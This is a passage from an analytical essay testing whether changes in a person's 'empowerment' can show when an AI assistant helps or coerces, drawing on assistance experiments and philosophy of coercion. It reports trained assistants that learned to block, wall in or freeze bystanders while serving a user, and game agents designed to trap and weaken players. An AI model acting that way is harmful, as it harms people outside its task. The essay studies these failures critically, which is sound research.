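- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might reach in n steps, given how it behaves.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state n steps ahead, given the helper's actions. In a deterministic world, this is close to effective empowerment.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

In one test, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a distant switch. Helpers with a long enough horizon went to the switch and stayed there. In another test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. Helpers that had a short horizon and weighted future steps heavily blocked the entrance. A dead end offers few moves, so the leader's measured empowerment stays higher if the leader never goes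 in. The hovering copilot made much the same mistake, because there too the goal was somewhere with few options.

A longer horizon solved the problem for these helpers, but not for the method of Du and colleagues, which Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested at horizons of one to twelve steps. That method opened the door only at horizons of two to five and left the corridor clear only at one and two, so only a horizon of two worked in both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's estimate mixes the helper's options with the leader's. They could tell which horizons worked only because they knew where the apple was. A designer who doesn't know what a person wants will have more trouble choosing a horizon.

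The results in larger environments were encouraging. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper that maximised the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game without movement, a helper distributed three kinds of goods to two consumers, who each wanted only two kinds. Consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper distributed goods at random, compared with about 8% both for helpers that maximised choice and for a helper trained on the consumers' preferences.

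In a game of tag, helpers trained to maximise the leader's choice protected it better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers think this is because the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it, while its choice changes at every step and so gives the helper more to learn from. If they are right, maximising choice helps partly because it is a convenient training signal, and that part of the benefit is not evidence that the leader needs choice.

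The helpers' reward in the foraging and tag games also contained information about the leader's goal, because the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, which they had already trained to pursue that goal. The leader's action probabilities are fairly even when several apples are within reach and concentrated on one action when it has to wait for a partner. The reward is ambiguous, though, because the probabilities may be just as even for a leader with no good moves as for one with many.

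### Cooks and programmers

Myers and colleagues tested their estimate of effective empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. On the grid with two blocks, it eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method. On harder grids, with up to ten blocks, it did much better than Du's method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

The next experiment used Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and prepare dishes. A program trained by imitation stood in for the person, and the assistant worked from images. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

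| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Method of Du and colleagues | Inferring the cook's reward | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, two assistants aimed to empower the cook but used different estimators of empowerment. One scored 91 and the other scored 5, while an assistant acting at random scored 69. Good results with one estimator therefore don't show that another will work.

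In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot would probably have produced a soup sooner. Following the cook's lead gave the cook's choice more effect on what happened next. Whether this is better help depends on whether the cook mainly wants soup or wants to decide how to run the kitchen. That can't be learned from a program trained by imitation, and Myers and colleagues list the lack of real people as one limitation of their work.

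Ellis, Myers and colleagues tested a coding assistant with real people in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, published in October 2025. The assistant suggests the next stretch of code while a programmer types. Much code is boilerplate, which almost anyone would write at that point, so typing it gives little information about how the program will turn out. The assistant should therefore write the boilerplate and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

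To train the assistant, the researchers cut existing programs at random points. Starting from each cut, they selected the longest stretch of code whose total probability, according to a language model, stayed above a threshold. The assistant learned to suggest that stretch and then stop. This training requires no user ratings.

The researchers first used a language model as the programmer and gave it 554 competition problems. In one set of runs, with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, 28.2% of programs passed all their tests when the assistant had this training, compared with 17.0% for the best alternative. The simulated programmer accepted 32% of the trained assistant's suggestions, but 54% of those from an untrained model limited to very short suggestions. Only 15.6% of the programs written with the untrained model worked, so a high acceptance rate is not good evidence of help.

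In the user study, 18 participants each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem without an assistant, and then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the empowerment assistant, and the other was an untrained model with a cap on the length of its suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which during the session.

| Result | Empowerment assistant | Untrained model |
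|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy it more in practice | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

All the differences the researchers tested were statistically significant except the one in relevance (p = 0.24). The results support this style of assistance, but they are weaker evidence that empowerment explains the difference, because the empowerment assistant also interrupted less often and made suggestions about half as long. People may simply prefer a quieter assistant. The reported results also don't include how many participants produced a working program, which was the most important measure in the simulations.

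People may even prefer conversations that could disempower them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users rated such conversations with an AI assistant more highly. Its definition of disempowerment is broader than a loss of empowerment in the technical sense, and covers conversations that risk distorting people's picture of reality, giving them value judgements that aren't really theirs, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations analysed. Still, 14 people's preferences don't show that an assistant empowered them.

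### A guarantee averaged over goals

Experiments can cover only a few tasks, so a general theorem would be valuable. Myers and colleagues prove one, which they believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. For a long enough horizon, it states that

√E ≤ (β/e) J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) √E

E is the person's effective empowerment, in natural units (1.44 bits each). J is the person's reward, averaged over the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant e is about 2.718. β describes how consistently the person chooses well. At zero they act at random, and at high values they nearly always take the best action. If β is 10 and E is 1, the person's average reward is at least 0.27.

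The theorem's two main assumptions are that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, so that no state is more likely to be rewarding than another, and that every state can eventually be reached. The theorem also assumes that the person is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning the probability of each action rises exponentially with its value to them.

The proof works roughly as follows:

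1. If every state stays reachable, the direct effects of any one action fade over a long enough period. The action still tells us something about the distant future, but only because it reveals what the person is aiming for. It therefore can't carry more information about the future than about the person's goal.
2. An action reveals something about the goal only if the person favours some actions over others, which a Boltzmann-rational person does only when some are worth more than others.
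3. The advantage of the actions the person chooses over random ones can't be larger than the reward the person gets from the chosen actions. High effective empowerment therefore requires a fairly high average reward.

The first step of the proof assumes that nothing the person does or suffers makes any state permanently unreachable. Death and permanent injury violate this assumption, so the proof excludes many of the cases where a test of coercion would be most useful.

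The theorem also guarantees only a minimum average reward. Suppose an assistant raises E from 1 to 4 while β stays at 10. This minimum rises from 0.27 to 0.54, but the person's average reward could fall from 0.8 to 0.6 without violating the theorem. The sign of a change in empowerment therefore doesn't determine the sign of the change in reward.

Even if the average rises, a particular person may lose. Suppose there are ten rooms, and rooms 1 to 4 are open. A locks room 1 and opens rooms 5 to 10. B's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3.17 bits, and B's chance of being able to enter a randomly chosen room rises from 40% to 90%. But B wants to reach B's daughter, who is in room 1, and can no longer do so. An increase averaged over possible goals doesn't help B achieve this one.

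Real goals are also far from evenly spread. Most people care a great deal about a few things and not at all about most of the ways the world could differ. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions of goals, but would generally need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. Working out that correction requires finding out what people want, which the method was supposed to avoid.

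*The Geometry of Empowerment*, an October 2026 follow-up by Ji, Levine and colleagues, makes these limits more precise. It studies a single agent that first acquires a set of skills, then learns which states are rewarding and picks the best skill. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve that favours no state over another, the agent's average reward is at least about half its empowerment, in natural units and on the researchers' scale. They stress that this is "a bound, not a ranking result", so a situation with more empowerment can still be worse, even on average.

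They illustrate this with one situation that offers two reliable outcomes and another that offers three less reliable ones. Suppose B has a panel with three buttons. Each button produces its own outcome 85% of the time and otherwise one of the other two, which gives B 0.83 bits of empowerment. A replaces it with a panel of two buttons that always work, which gives B 1 bit. Suppose also that the value of each outcome to B is an independent draw from a standard bell curve, and that B presses the best button available. B then gets 0.66 on average from the old panel and 0.56 from the new one. The test classifies A's action as help, but B is worse off on average, even though B's goals are evenly spread.

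Ji and colleagues prove that when goals are uneven, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and gain almost nothing from it. Similarly, an agent in a continuous world may be able to bring about a huge number of outcomes that hardly differ. A thermostat with 10,000 distinct settings between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees gives its owner 13.3 bits of empowerment, but in winter a switch that turns the heating on or off is much more useful, even though it gives only 1 bit.

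The same problem affects training. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night. The researchers chose to count only control over the agent's inventory. If they had also counted control over health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to make itself less healthy. Under the broader measure, an assistant would be counted as helping people whenever it gave them a new way to become ill.

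### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

The experiments and theorems give some support to raising a person's empowerment as a policy for a helper who doesn't know what the person wants. They don't support the stronger claim that helping consists in raising empowerment. For example, cash is a sensible gift for a stranger because it has many uses, but if the giver knows the stranger needs insulin, insulin is a better gift even though it has fewer uses.

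The experiments rely on the distinction between helping a person and raising their empowerment. The researchers judged their assistants by whether the other agent achieved its goal, measured in landings, apples, soups and working programs. If help were the same as increased empowerment, they would have had no need to check this, and the hovering copilot would have been a success. In the first grid experiment, the assistant that knew the goal was the better helper, whatever it did to the person's other options, because it got the person there from the centre in 1.91 steps, compared with 4.8 for the empowerment assistant.

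People often choose goals that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. Heitzig and Potham also object that the standard measure gives no way to weigh one person's power against another's. This matters whenever an assistant serves one person at the expense of a bystander, which Yang and colleagues found can happen.

A test of an assistant's behaviour can also usually draw on more information than the assistant had when it acted. The assistant has to act before it knows much about the person, so a policy that does well on average may be the best it can do. By the time someone judges its behaviour, the person may have said where they were going, tried the handle of room 1, or complained that it was locked. An assistant may be wise not to guess the person's goal from such evidence, because a wrong guess can lead it to put a block on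 top of the goal, but an auditor who looks only at the change in empowerment will mistake the locked door for help.

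## Is every loss of options coercion?

The third claim is that A coerces B whenever A lowers B's empowerment. The earlier example of a box carelessly left on a grid is a counterexample, but it was invented and the loss was tiny. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence against the claim, because their assistants often took options from bystanders even though nobody had trained them to.

### Losses to bystanders

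Each of their simulations takes place on a grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander are programs that plan routes to their own goals, and neither one's reward depends on the other's. The assistant learns by trial and error to serve the user. When it learns to raise the user's empowerment, it has no information about either one's goal.

By Yang and colleagues' definition, an assistant disempowers the bystander when

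J_B(π_A) < J_B(π_ref)

Here π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant, which in the experiments is the random assistant. J_B is the bystander's three-step empowerment summed over an episode, with later moments discounted, and averaged over starting positions and the ways events can unfold. The comparison does not depend on why the bystander's empowerment is lower or whether anyone intended it.

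They also prove a theorem about when this must happen. A trade-off action raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least some minimum amount, compared with what the reference assistant would do. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if its extra trade-off actions lower the bystander's empowerment by more than everything else it does differently could raise it. Suppose the trained assistant takes five more trade-off actions per episode than the reference assistant, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits. The bystander loses at least 2 bits from these actions. If it gains at most 1.5 bits from the other differences in the assistant's behavior, its net loss is at least 0.5 bits.

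This proof does little more than add up gains and losses. In practice, the hard part would be finding a limit on the other gains. The proof doesn't use the size of the user's gain, but that gain explains why an assistant trained to serve the user would keep choosing these actions.

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers generated 400 layouts and varied the assistant's aim and abilities. Some assistants had a body, which took up a square and could move the boxes next to it. Others had no body and could move boxes from a distance. The assistants disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on their aim and abilities.

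So the problem doesn't depend on one unusual map, but these percentages are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a hospital or an office. The layout generator starts the user where boxes can shut it in, so there is usually something to move. The simulated bystander also can't ask for the box to be put back, which most people would try first.

### Blocking, neglecting and freezing

One of the four ways bystanders lost empowerment was that, in some layouts, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal. The assistant didn't know where that goal was, so it can't have been trying to block it. The loss may also be very small in bits. On open ground, someone who can step to any of four neighbouring squares or stay put can reach 25 squares in three steps. If an assistant stands on one of the farthest, 24 remain, a loss of 0.06 bits. The blocked square may be the only one the bystander cares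 about, but people block each other in this way whenever they sit down on a crowded train.

In other layouts, the assistant narrowed a passage that the bystander needed. Yang and colleagues treat the closing of a passage as a special case of their theorem, in which one action leaves the bystander with fewer reachable positions than another would. A removal firm that parks its van across an alley does the same to anyone whose car is at the far end. Those drivers have good reason to complain that they are obstructed, but they are not being coerced.

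On at least one definition, though, this would be coercion. The philosopher J. R. Lucas wrote in 1966 that force is used against a man when, despite all his efforts, he is prevented from doing something that he wants to do and could otherwise have done alone (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry). Lucas counted all such force as coercion. Read literally, his definition covers the driver stuck behind the van, as well as anyone who finds the only toilet on a train occupied. But Lucas was explaining how a state carries out its decisions against people who resist them, and neither the removal firm nor the assistant has made a decision about where the driver should go.

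The bystander who starts out trapped behind a box is a stranger case, because the trained assistant does nothing to it, and the bystander loses options only by comparison with a random assistant. Suppose the bystander has 0 bits of empowerment while the box is there and 2 bits once it has gone, and a random assistant has a 5% chance of moving the box at each step. If the box never comes back, the bystander will be free for about 32 of 50 steps on average, for an undiscounted total of about 65 bits. With a trained assistant that never touches the box, the total is zero. The bystander has therefore lost about 65 bits compared with having a random assistant, but nothing compared with having no assistant.

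The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* entry describes a similar case. Snow has blocked someone's front door, and a person outside could easily clear it but doesn't. Some philosophers think this failure to act doesn't make the person inside unfree, while others think it does, at least when the person outside is responsible for the failure or the obstacle is easy to remove. The second view seems reasonable for an assistant that could free the bystander without making the user worse off. But the dispute is about freedom, and it would be odd for either side to say the person outside is coercing anyone.

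Freezing is the only one of the four that resembles force. Some assistants could hold the bystander still for several steps, and learned to do so while training only to serve the user. If freezing is coercion, it is what Kiener calls physical coercion, which works by force rather than threats. Nozick's account covers only threats, and according to the *Coercion* entry most later writers have followed him. Those who disagree point out that force and threats often serve the same purpose. A prison, for example, keeps people inside with both walls and penalties for escaping.

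One way to separate freezing from the other cases is to ask whether the action would still help the user if there were no bystander. Moving a box out of the user's way would, but freezing wouldn't, because it benefits the user only by controlling what the bystander does. This test can also separate actions that look alike. An assistant might push a box into a passage because it was in the user's way, or to keep the bystander from getting in the user's way. The bystander loses the same number of bits in both cases, but only the second is much like coercion.

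None of the four involves a demand. The assistant doesn't tell the bystander to do anything, and the bystander can't get its options back by complying. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a theory of how AI systems benefit and wrong people, gives ransomware as an example of coercion. Ransomware locks people out of their data until they pay. People can lose the same access when a hard drive fails or a technician wipes it by mistake, but in those cases nobody demands payment.

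### Dividing an assistant between two people

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on another 110 layouts, which differed in the positions of a goal and of a key that each person had to collect first. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no statistically significant effect on it in the other 48%.

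Across the 106 layouts, the user earned significantly less reward than with the assistant trained for the user alone, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the one illustrated layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

How to judge this trade depends on whether the bystander's original losses were coercion. If they were, the user has little to complain about, because nobody is entitled to help that works by coercing other people. If they were ordinary side effects, the assistant's efforts have to be divided between two people, and someone who has bought an assistant may reasonably expect more than half. Yang and colleagues suggest that the joint assistant may fit society's values better in some sense, but they leave the question open because it depends on whose interests an assistant should serve.

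Adding two people's empowerment together doesn't rule out coercion either. Suppose an action takes the user from two reachable rooms to eight, and the bystander from eight to four. The user gains 2 bits and the bystander loses 1. The sum rises, so the joint assistant should take the action. The same arithmetic would allow it to freeze the bystander, as long as the user gained more than the bystander lost.

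### Game characters that minimise empowerment

The assistants in these experiments lowered the bystander's empowerment while pursuing something else. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built video game characters that do it on purpose. They wanted opponents that could cope with new maps and new abilities without being reprogrammed. Before each move, the character looks three steps ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected value of

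0.5 × (own empowerment) − 0.5 × (player's empowerment) + 0.1 × (influence on what the player senses)

The last term keeps the character close enough to the player to interfere. The designers also made the actions of wounded characters fail more often. In many games a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can until it dies, so a measure that covers only three steps ahead may not reflect the wound. In their version, when a character has one of its four health points left, three in four of its moves have no effect.

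In one scenario, the character and the player were on a platform surrounded by lava. When the character could only walk, it approached the player and got in the way. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back. The researchers then gave it the power to heal, which they expected to be of little use to an opponent. The character still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player whenever death was near, keeping the player alive but too weak to escape. The researchers call this super-villain behaviour. The character kept the player alive because having a living player to control raised its own empowerment. When the researchers reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment, it let the player die.

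These are descriptions of single scenarios, with no statistics over many games, but they show that minimising someone's empowerment looks like assault and captivity. The character uses a lot of force, so on a broad definition some of this is physical coercion. But it makes no demand, so the player cannot satisfy it by complying.

The character couldn't use a threat, because threats work by changing which action the victim chooses, and this character predicts the player's moves as if they were all equally likely. Its aim of minimising the player's empowerment also conflicts with what most threats require. A robber has to leave the victim able to reach for a wallet, but the character best achieves its aim when the victim can't do anything.

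The healing is also a problem for the test, because a dead player has no empowerment, so each dose leaves the player with more than they would have had without it. If an auditor judges one action at a time, the healing counts as help. The villain's behavior counts as coercion only if the auditor compares the player's current empowerment with what it was before the first push.

### What coercion needs besides a loss

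In the *Coercion* entry's simplified version of Nozick's account, A coerces B out of doing something when A aims to stop B from doing it and credibly tells B that A will bring about an unwelcome consequence if B does it, and B refrains partly for that reason. The case of the bystander behind the box meets none of these conditions. The bystander stays because it can't get out, not because anyone told it to stay or because it decided to.

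If force counts as coercion, coercion doesn't always require a demand, because a jailer need not ask a prisoner for anything. The jailer and the robber both mean to control what someone else does. The philosopher Scott Anderson builds his account of coercion around this aim. He holds that coercers use their power over others to enforce decisions about what those people will or won't do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Friedrich von Hayek held that an obstacle makes people less free only if other people created it intentionally. On this view, a recession that nobody planned can take away many of a worker's options without making the worker any less free. Requiring intention seems too strict for unfreedom, but it is much more plausible for coercion.

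However, the intention must be to get the other person to do something. The *Coercion* entry describes someone who arranges for a social rival to sit between two dreary bores at a dinner party. This person intends to make the rival's evening worse, and the rival loses the option of better company. But this is spite rather than coercion unless the aim is to get the rival to do something, such as leave early.

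Philosophers disagree about whether coercion also requires a wrong, as the earlier example of the police officer saying "drop the gun" showed. Alan Wertheimer, the most prominent defender of a moral baseline, thinks a threat coerces only if carrying it out would leave the victim worse off than they ought to be, often by violating a right, and the victim has no reasonable choice but to give in. A wrong is not enough by itself, because someone who carelessly blocks a fire exit does wrong without coercing anybody.

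Rights help explain why competition isn't coercion. Suppose an assistant books the last free meeting room for its user. Everyone else in the office loses an option, and the booking secures the room by excluding them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that whoever wins a place in an overcrowded profession or does best in a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment. He thought that the losers have no right to be spared this, and that society should step in only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force. If the assistant had deleted a colleague's earlier booking, the colleague would have had a real grievance, even though the loss in bits would have been the same.

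One definition comes closer to treating a loss of options as enough for coercion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cites a philosopher, Wood, who defines coercion as limiting someone's range of acceptable choices to a single option. The paper suggests that a search engine could exert coercive power over users who rely on it if it hid some results to serve its own objectives, even though it would make no demand of them.

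But even this definition is much narrower than a loss of empowerment. Someone whose acceptable choices fall from 1,000 to 500 has lost 1 bit, and so has someone whose choices fall from two to one, but only the second person is left with a single acceptable choice. The measure also doesn't distinguish acceptable choices from unacceptable ones, so it can't show when someone has only one acceptable choice left.

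### Harm without coercion

Supporters can accept all of this and reply that the measure doesn't have to detect coercion. Yang and colleagues use the bystander's loss of empowerment as a measure of harm, and someone shut in a corridor is shut in whatever the assistant intended. An engineer testing an assistant before release may well find harm more useful to measure, because intentions can't be read directly from a trained network and the blocking has to be fixed whether or not it was intended.

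This is a good reply, and it preserves most of what the experiments found, but it requires giving up the third claim. Some cases also remain hard because a loss of empowerment isn't always a harm. The colleagues who wanted the meeting room may not have needed it, and it is debatable whether an assistant that ignores a trapped bystander harms it. But a false alarm about harm usually requires only a second look at the layout.

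A false finding of coercion can do more harm, because it affects what people owe each other. Kiener explains that coercion can invalidate consent and reduce victims' blame for what they do. Suppose one tenant signs a lease because another family has just taken the only other flat in town, and a second signs because the landlord has threatened to have the tenant beaten. Only the first has validly agreed to the lease, despite losing an alternative. An auditor who treated every loss of options as coercion would have to declare both leases void.

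## Does coercion always reduce options?

The fourth claim is that B's empowerment falls whenever A coerces B. An auditor needs this to be true in order not to miss coercion. It can sound true by definition. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from coercion, which they say involves "forced restriction of the decision-making space". The forum post *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* treats coercion as easier to define than manipulation, because people feel it when their options narrow.

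But in the post's own example, coercion doesn't reduce the number of options. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received satellite reports of a nuclear attack and decided not to pass them on. The post imagines a gunman who forces him to keep quiet. Petrov has two options before the gunman arrives, passing on the reports or not, and two afterwards, keeping quiet or dying.

### What blackmail takes away

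Suppose A has the only copy of a compromising photograph of B, and threatens to publish it unless B pays $5,000.

| | If B pays | If B doesn't pay | B's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | Money gone, secret safe | Money kept, secret safe | 1 bit |
| After the threat | Money gone, secret safe | Money kept, secret out | 1 bit |

B has lost the option of keeping both the money and the secret. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made this loss part of his account of coercion, writing that the coercer "can close tight the conjunctive option" of refusing the demand and escaping the consequence (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Coercion* entry). But the threat also creates a new option, in which B keeps the money and the secret comes out. Measured by empowerment, the new option fully replaces the one B lost.

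Goal-attainment power gives the same result if it counts goals equally. Suppose the possible goals are the four combinations of money (kept or gone) and secret (safe or out). B can attain two of them before the threat and two after it, so the change is zero. Including broader goals, such as keeping the secret safe whatever happens to the money, makes no difference as long as the list treats all four combinations alike. Taking one or more combinations as a goal gives 15 possible goals, and B can attain 12 before the threat and 12 after it. An analyst could remove exposure from the list because hardly anyone wants it, but that would weight options by their value.

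Blackmail can even increase effective empowerment. Before the threat, B was certain not to give A $5,000, so B's effective empowerment was zero bits. If the threat makes B certain to pay, it stays at zero. But if the threat makes B equally likely to pay or refuse, it rises to 1 bit, and the test classifies the blackmail as help.

The result also depends on whether B has a copy of the photograph too, which shouldn't matter. Suppose B has one and could always have published it. B then had four possible outcomes before the threat, or 2 bits. After the threat, B can still pay and keep quiet, or pay and publish, but if B refuses to pay, the secret comes out whatever B does. That leaves three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. The threat now counts as coercion because it replaces one outcome with another that B could already bring about.

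### Threats to kill

Suppose A threatens to kill B unless B pays, and that without A, B would have seven distinguishable futures after either choice. At a horizon of one step, the threat doesn't change B's empowerment, because B has two possible outcomes without the threat (alive with the money or alive without it) and two with it (alive without the money or dead). Over a longer horizon, the threat reduces B's possible outcomes from 14 to eight, seven after paying and one after refusing, so empowerment falls from 3.81 bits to 3.00.

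So over a long enough horizon, this threat does register as a loss of empowerment, because death closes off everything that would have come later. But a threat to kill B for refusing to pay can never reduce B's empowerment by more than 1 bit, however many futures would have followed each choice, because B keeps all the futures that follow from paying. Locking two of B's four doors causes as large a loss. The loss grows if the demand rules out more. If B had ten choices with seven futures after each, and A threatened to kill B for taking any but one of them, B would go from 6.13 bits to 3.00. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much A forbids, and once the penalty is death, making the penalty worse can't increase the loss.

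A longer horizon helps the test detect blackmail only if exposure would restrict what B can do later. If B would lose a job and several friends, and have three futures left instead of seven, the threat reduces B's outcomes from 14 to ten, a loss of 0.49 bits. If exposure would humiliate B without restricting B's later options, B still has 14 outcomes after the threat.

An auditor would also have to measure B's empowerment while the threat is pending. If losing the money closes off none of B's futures, B has seven again after paying the robber, as many as someone who was never robbed.

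### When a threat raises the count

Suppose a government starts jailing its critics, and an analyst's model of the world records only whether each person is in jail. Before the change, a would-be critic stays out of jail whether or not they speak, so there is one possible outcome and they have 0 bits of empowerment. Afterwards, speaking leads to jail and silence doesn't, so there are two possible outcomes and they have 1 bit. By this measure, the change counts as helping critics, because they can now control whether they go to jail.

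A longer horizon doesn't correct this. Suppose the model also records seven futures open to anyone who stays out of jail. Before the change, speaking and silence both lead to the same seven, so empowerment is 2.81 bits. Afterwards, silence still leads to those seven but speaking leads only to jail, which makes eight outcomes and raises empowerment to 3.00 bits.

The obvious remedy is to record whether the person has spoken. The critic then has two outcomes both before and after the change at a short horizon, and goes from 14 to eight at a long one, as with the threat to kill. But this requires the analyst to know in advance which behaviour someone might punish. Models fairly often leave out speech. Yang and colleagues, for example, recorded only where the bystander ended up. That was reasonable for people moving around a grid, but it would leave out too much about people living under a government.

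### Do threats reduce freedom?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether coercion reduces freedom. Thomas Hobbes wrote that "Feare, and Liberty are consistent", since nothing physically stops a robber's victim from keeping the wallet. Garnett (2022) writes in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* that the philosopher Hillel Steiner still defends this view, holding that neither threats nor offers make anyone less free.

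Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, illustrates Steiner's argument with a parking example. A driver may give up a parking space because of a $10 fine for using it or a $10,000 reward for leaving it empty. Both work by making the driver prefer to park elsewhere, and the reward will usually work better. If the fine took away the driver's freedom to park there, the reward would too. Hardly anyone who thinks of freedom as the absence of obstacles wants to say that the reward takes away freedom, so Steiner concludes that neither the reward nor the fine does.

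Carter accepts the argument for single actions but not for combinations of them. Someone may be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach, but unable to do both because they are too far apart. Similarly, a robber leaves the victim free to keep the money and free to walk away, but not to keep the money and walk away. Matthew Kramer (2010) makes the same reply. He holds that a person is free to do something if and only if nothing prevents them from doing it, and the robber prevents the combination.

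Carter therefore measures overall freedom by counting the sets of actions that a person can perform together, allowing for the chance that someone would prevent them. A person who can do any one of three things, but no more than one, has three such sets, while a person who can do any combination of them has seven. Violence that makes an action impossible removes every set containing that action, but a threat removes only some of them. This explains why carrying out a threat restricts freedom more than making it does.

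This apparent defence of the fourth claim doesn't carry over to empowerment, because Carter counts the actions people can take, whereas empowerment counts the outcomes that can result. In Carter's example, writers in Nazi Germany could publish something forbidden, but the threat of the concentration camp removed the option of then writing more of the same and walking down the road unharmed. Being sent to a camp is not another action that makes up for the lost sequence, but it is another outcome, so empowerment counts it. An analyst could exclude outcomes that are merely penalties, but would need something other than the count of options to decide which outcomes those are.

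Even for freedom, Carter describes the link between threats and lost options as an empirical generalisation with exceptions. Blackmail often does remove options, because other people can react in ways that restrict B. Suppose A threatens to publish a photograph unless B complies. If B refuses, A publishes it and B's employer dismisses B. Without wages B can't buy an airline ticket, so the airline would stop B from boarding. But this depends on how other people would react. A priest who threatens a believer with eternal damnation may control what the believer does without removing any options in this world. B also need not lose any options if A threatens to harm someone B loves, or if A is bluffing.

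Carter thinks that bluffs and threats against third parties matter little for politics, because rulers who can't carry out their threats don't stay in control for long and punishing people's relatives causes resentment. That may be right about governments, but an auditor has to judge individual cases, and kidnappers who demand a ransom routinely threaten third parties.

Garnett gives a more extreme example of an empty threat. A implants a chip in B's heart that lets A kill B at any time, and uses it to make B obey every whim. After five years the chip fails, but nobody knows, and B serves A for five more years. During those years, B could defy A without consequence. By both Carter's measure and empowerment, B regains those options on the day the chip fails, though B's life hasn't changed.

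Garnett concludes that coercion, which means having to submit to another person's will, is a separate evil from having fewer options. A defender of the fourth claim could insist that B is merely deceived during the second five years. Garnett replies that we would then just need another word for what B suffers throughout all ten. This seems right, since an auditor who found someone shining A's shoes for fear of death would not want to have the chip inspected before calling it coercion.

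### Counting costs instead of options

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another, defines coercion as changing the incentives attached to a target's options by threatening and imposing costs, rather than as restricting those options. The target then changes its behaviour to avoid or reduce the costs. Because AI agents may not experience harm, the definition also covers effects on things an agent depends on, such as its tools or its ability to complete a task. Under this definition, blackmail counts as coercion however many options the victim has left.

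A definition based on harm has to say how much harm is enough. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) suggests that A coerces B only if complying is better for B than refusing by more than some threshold. "Your money or your life" clearly meets this condition, while "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" clearly doesn't. Zimmerman isn't sure about "your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer", where giving in saves B a dollar. There probably isn't a precise threshold, but this measure still distinguishes the threats by how bad they are for the victim. Counting the immediate outcomes can't do that, since each threat replaces one outcome with another.

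### Worse off than what?

Whether an act leaves someone worse off depends on the baseline, and so does whether it changes their empowerment. In "Coercion" (1969), Nozick used the "normal or natural or expected course of events" as the baseline. The *Coercion* entry explains that this can mean what the influenced agent would predict or what morality requires. In a robbery, both readings give the same baseline, because the victim would not expect to be robbed and morality requires that they not be.

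The predicted and moral baselines differ in Nozick's case of a slave-owner who beats a slave every day. The owner proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. The slave expected a beating anyway, so by the predicted baseline this is an offer. Morally, nobody should be beating the slave, so by the moral baseline it is a threat. Nozick thinks it is a threat.

The empowerment test detects no loss here whether the baseline is the predicted course of events or a moral one without beatings. In the predicted course, the slave can do the task or not, and the owner beats the slave either way. In the moral course, the slave has the same choice and is not beaten either way. After the proposal, the slave can do the task and escape the beating, or not do it and be beaten. Each situation has two possible outcomes, so the slave's empowerment is 1 bit in all three. The test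 detects a loss only if the moral baseline also supposes that the slave is free, because a free person has many other options.

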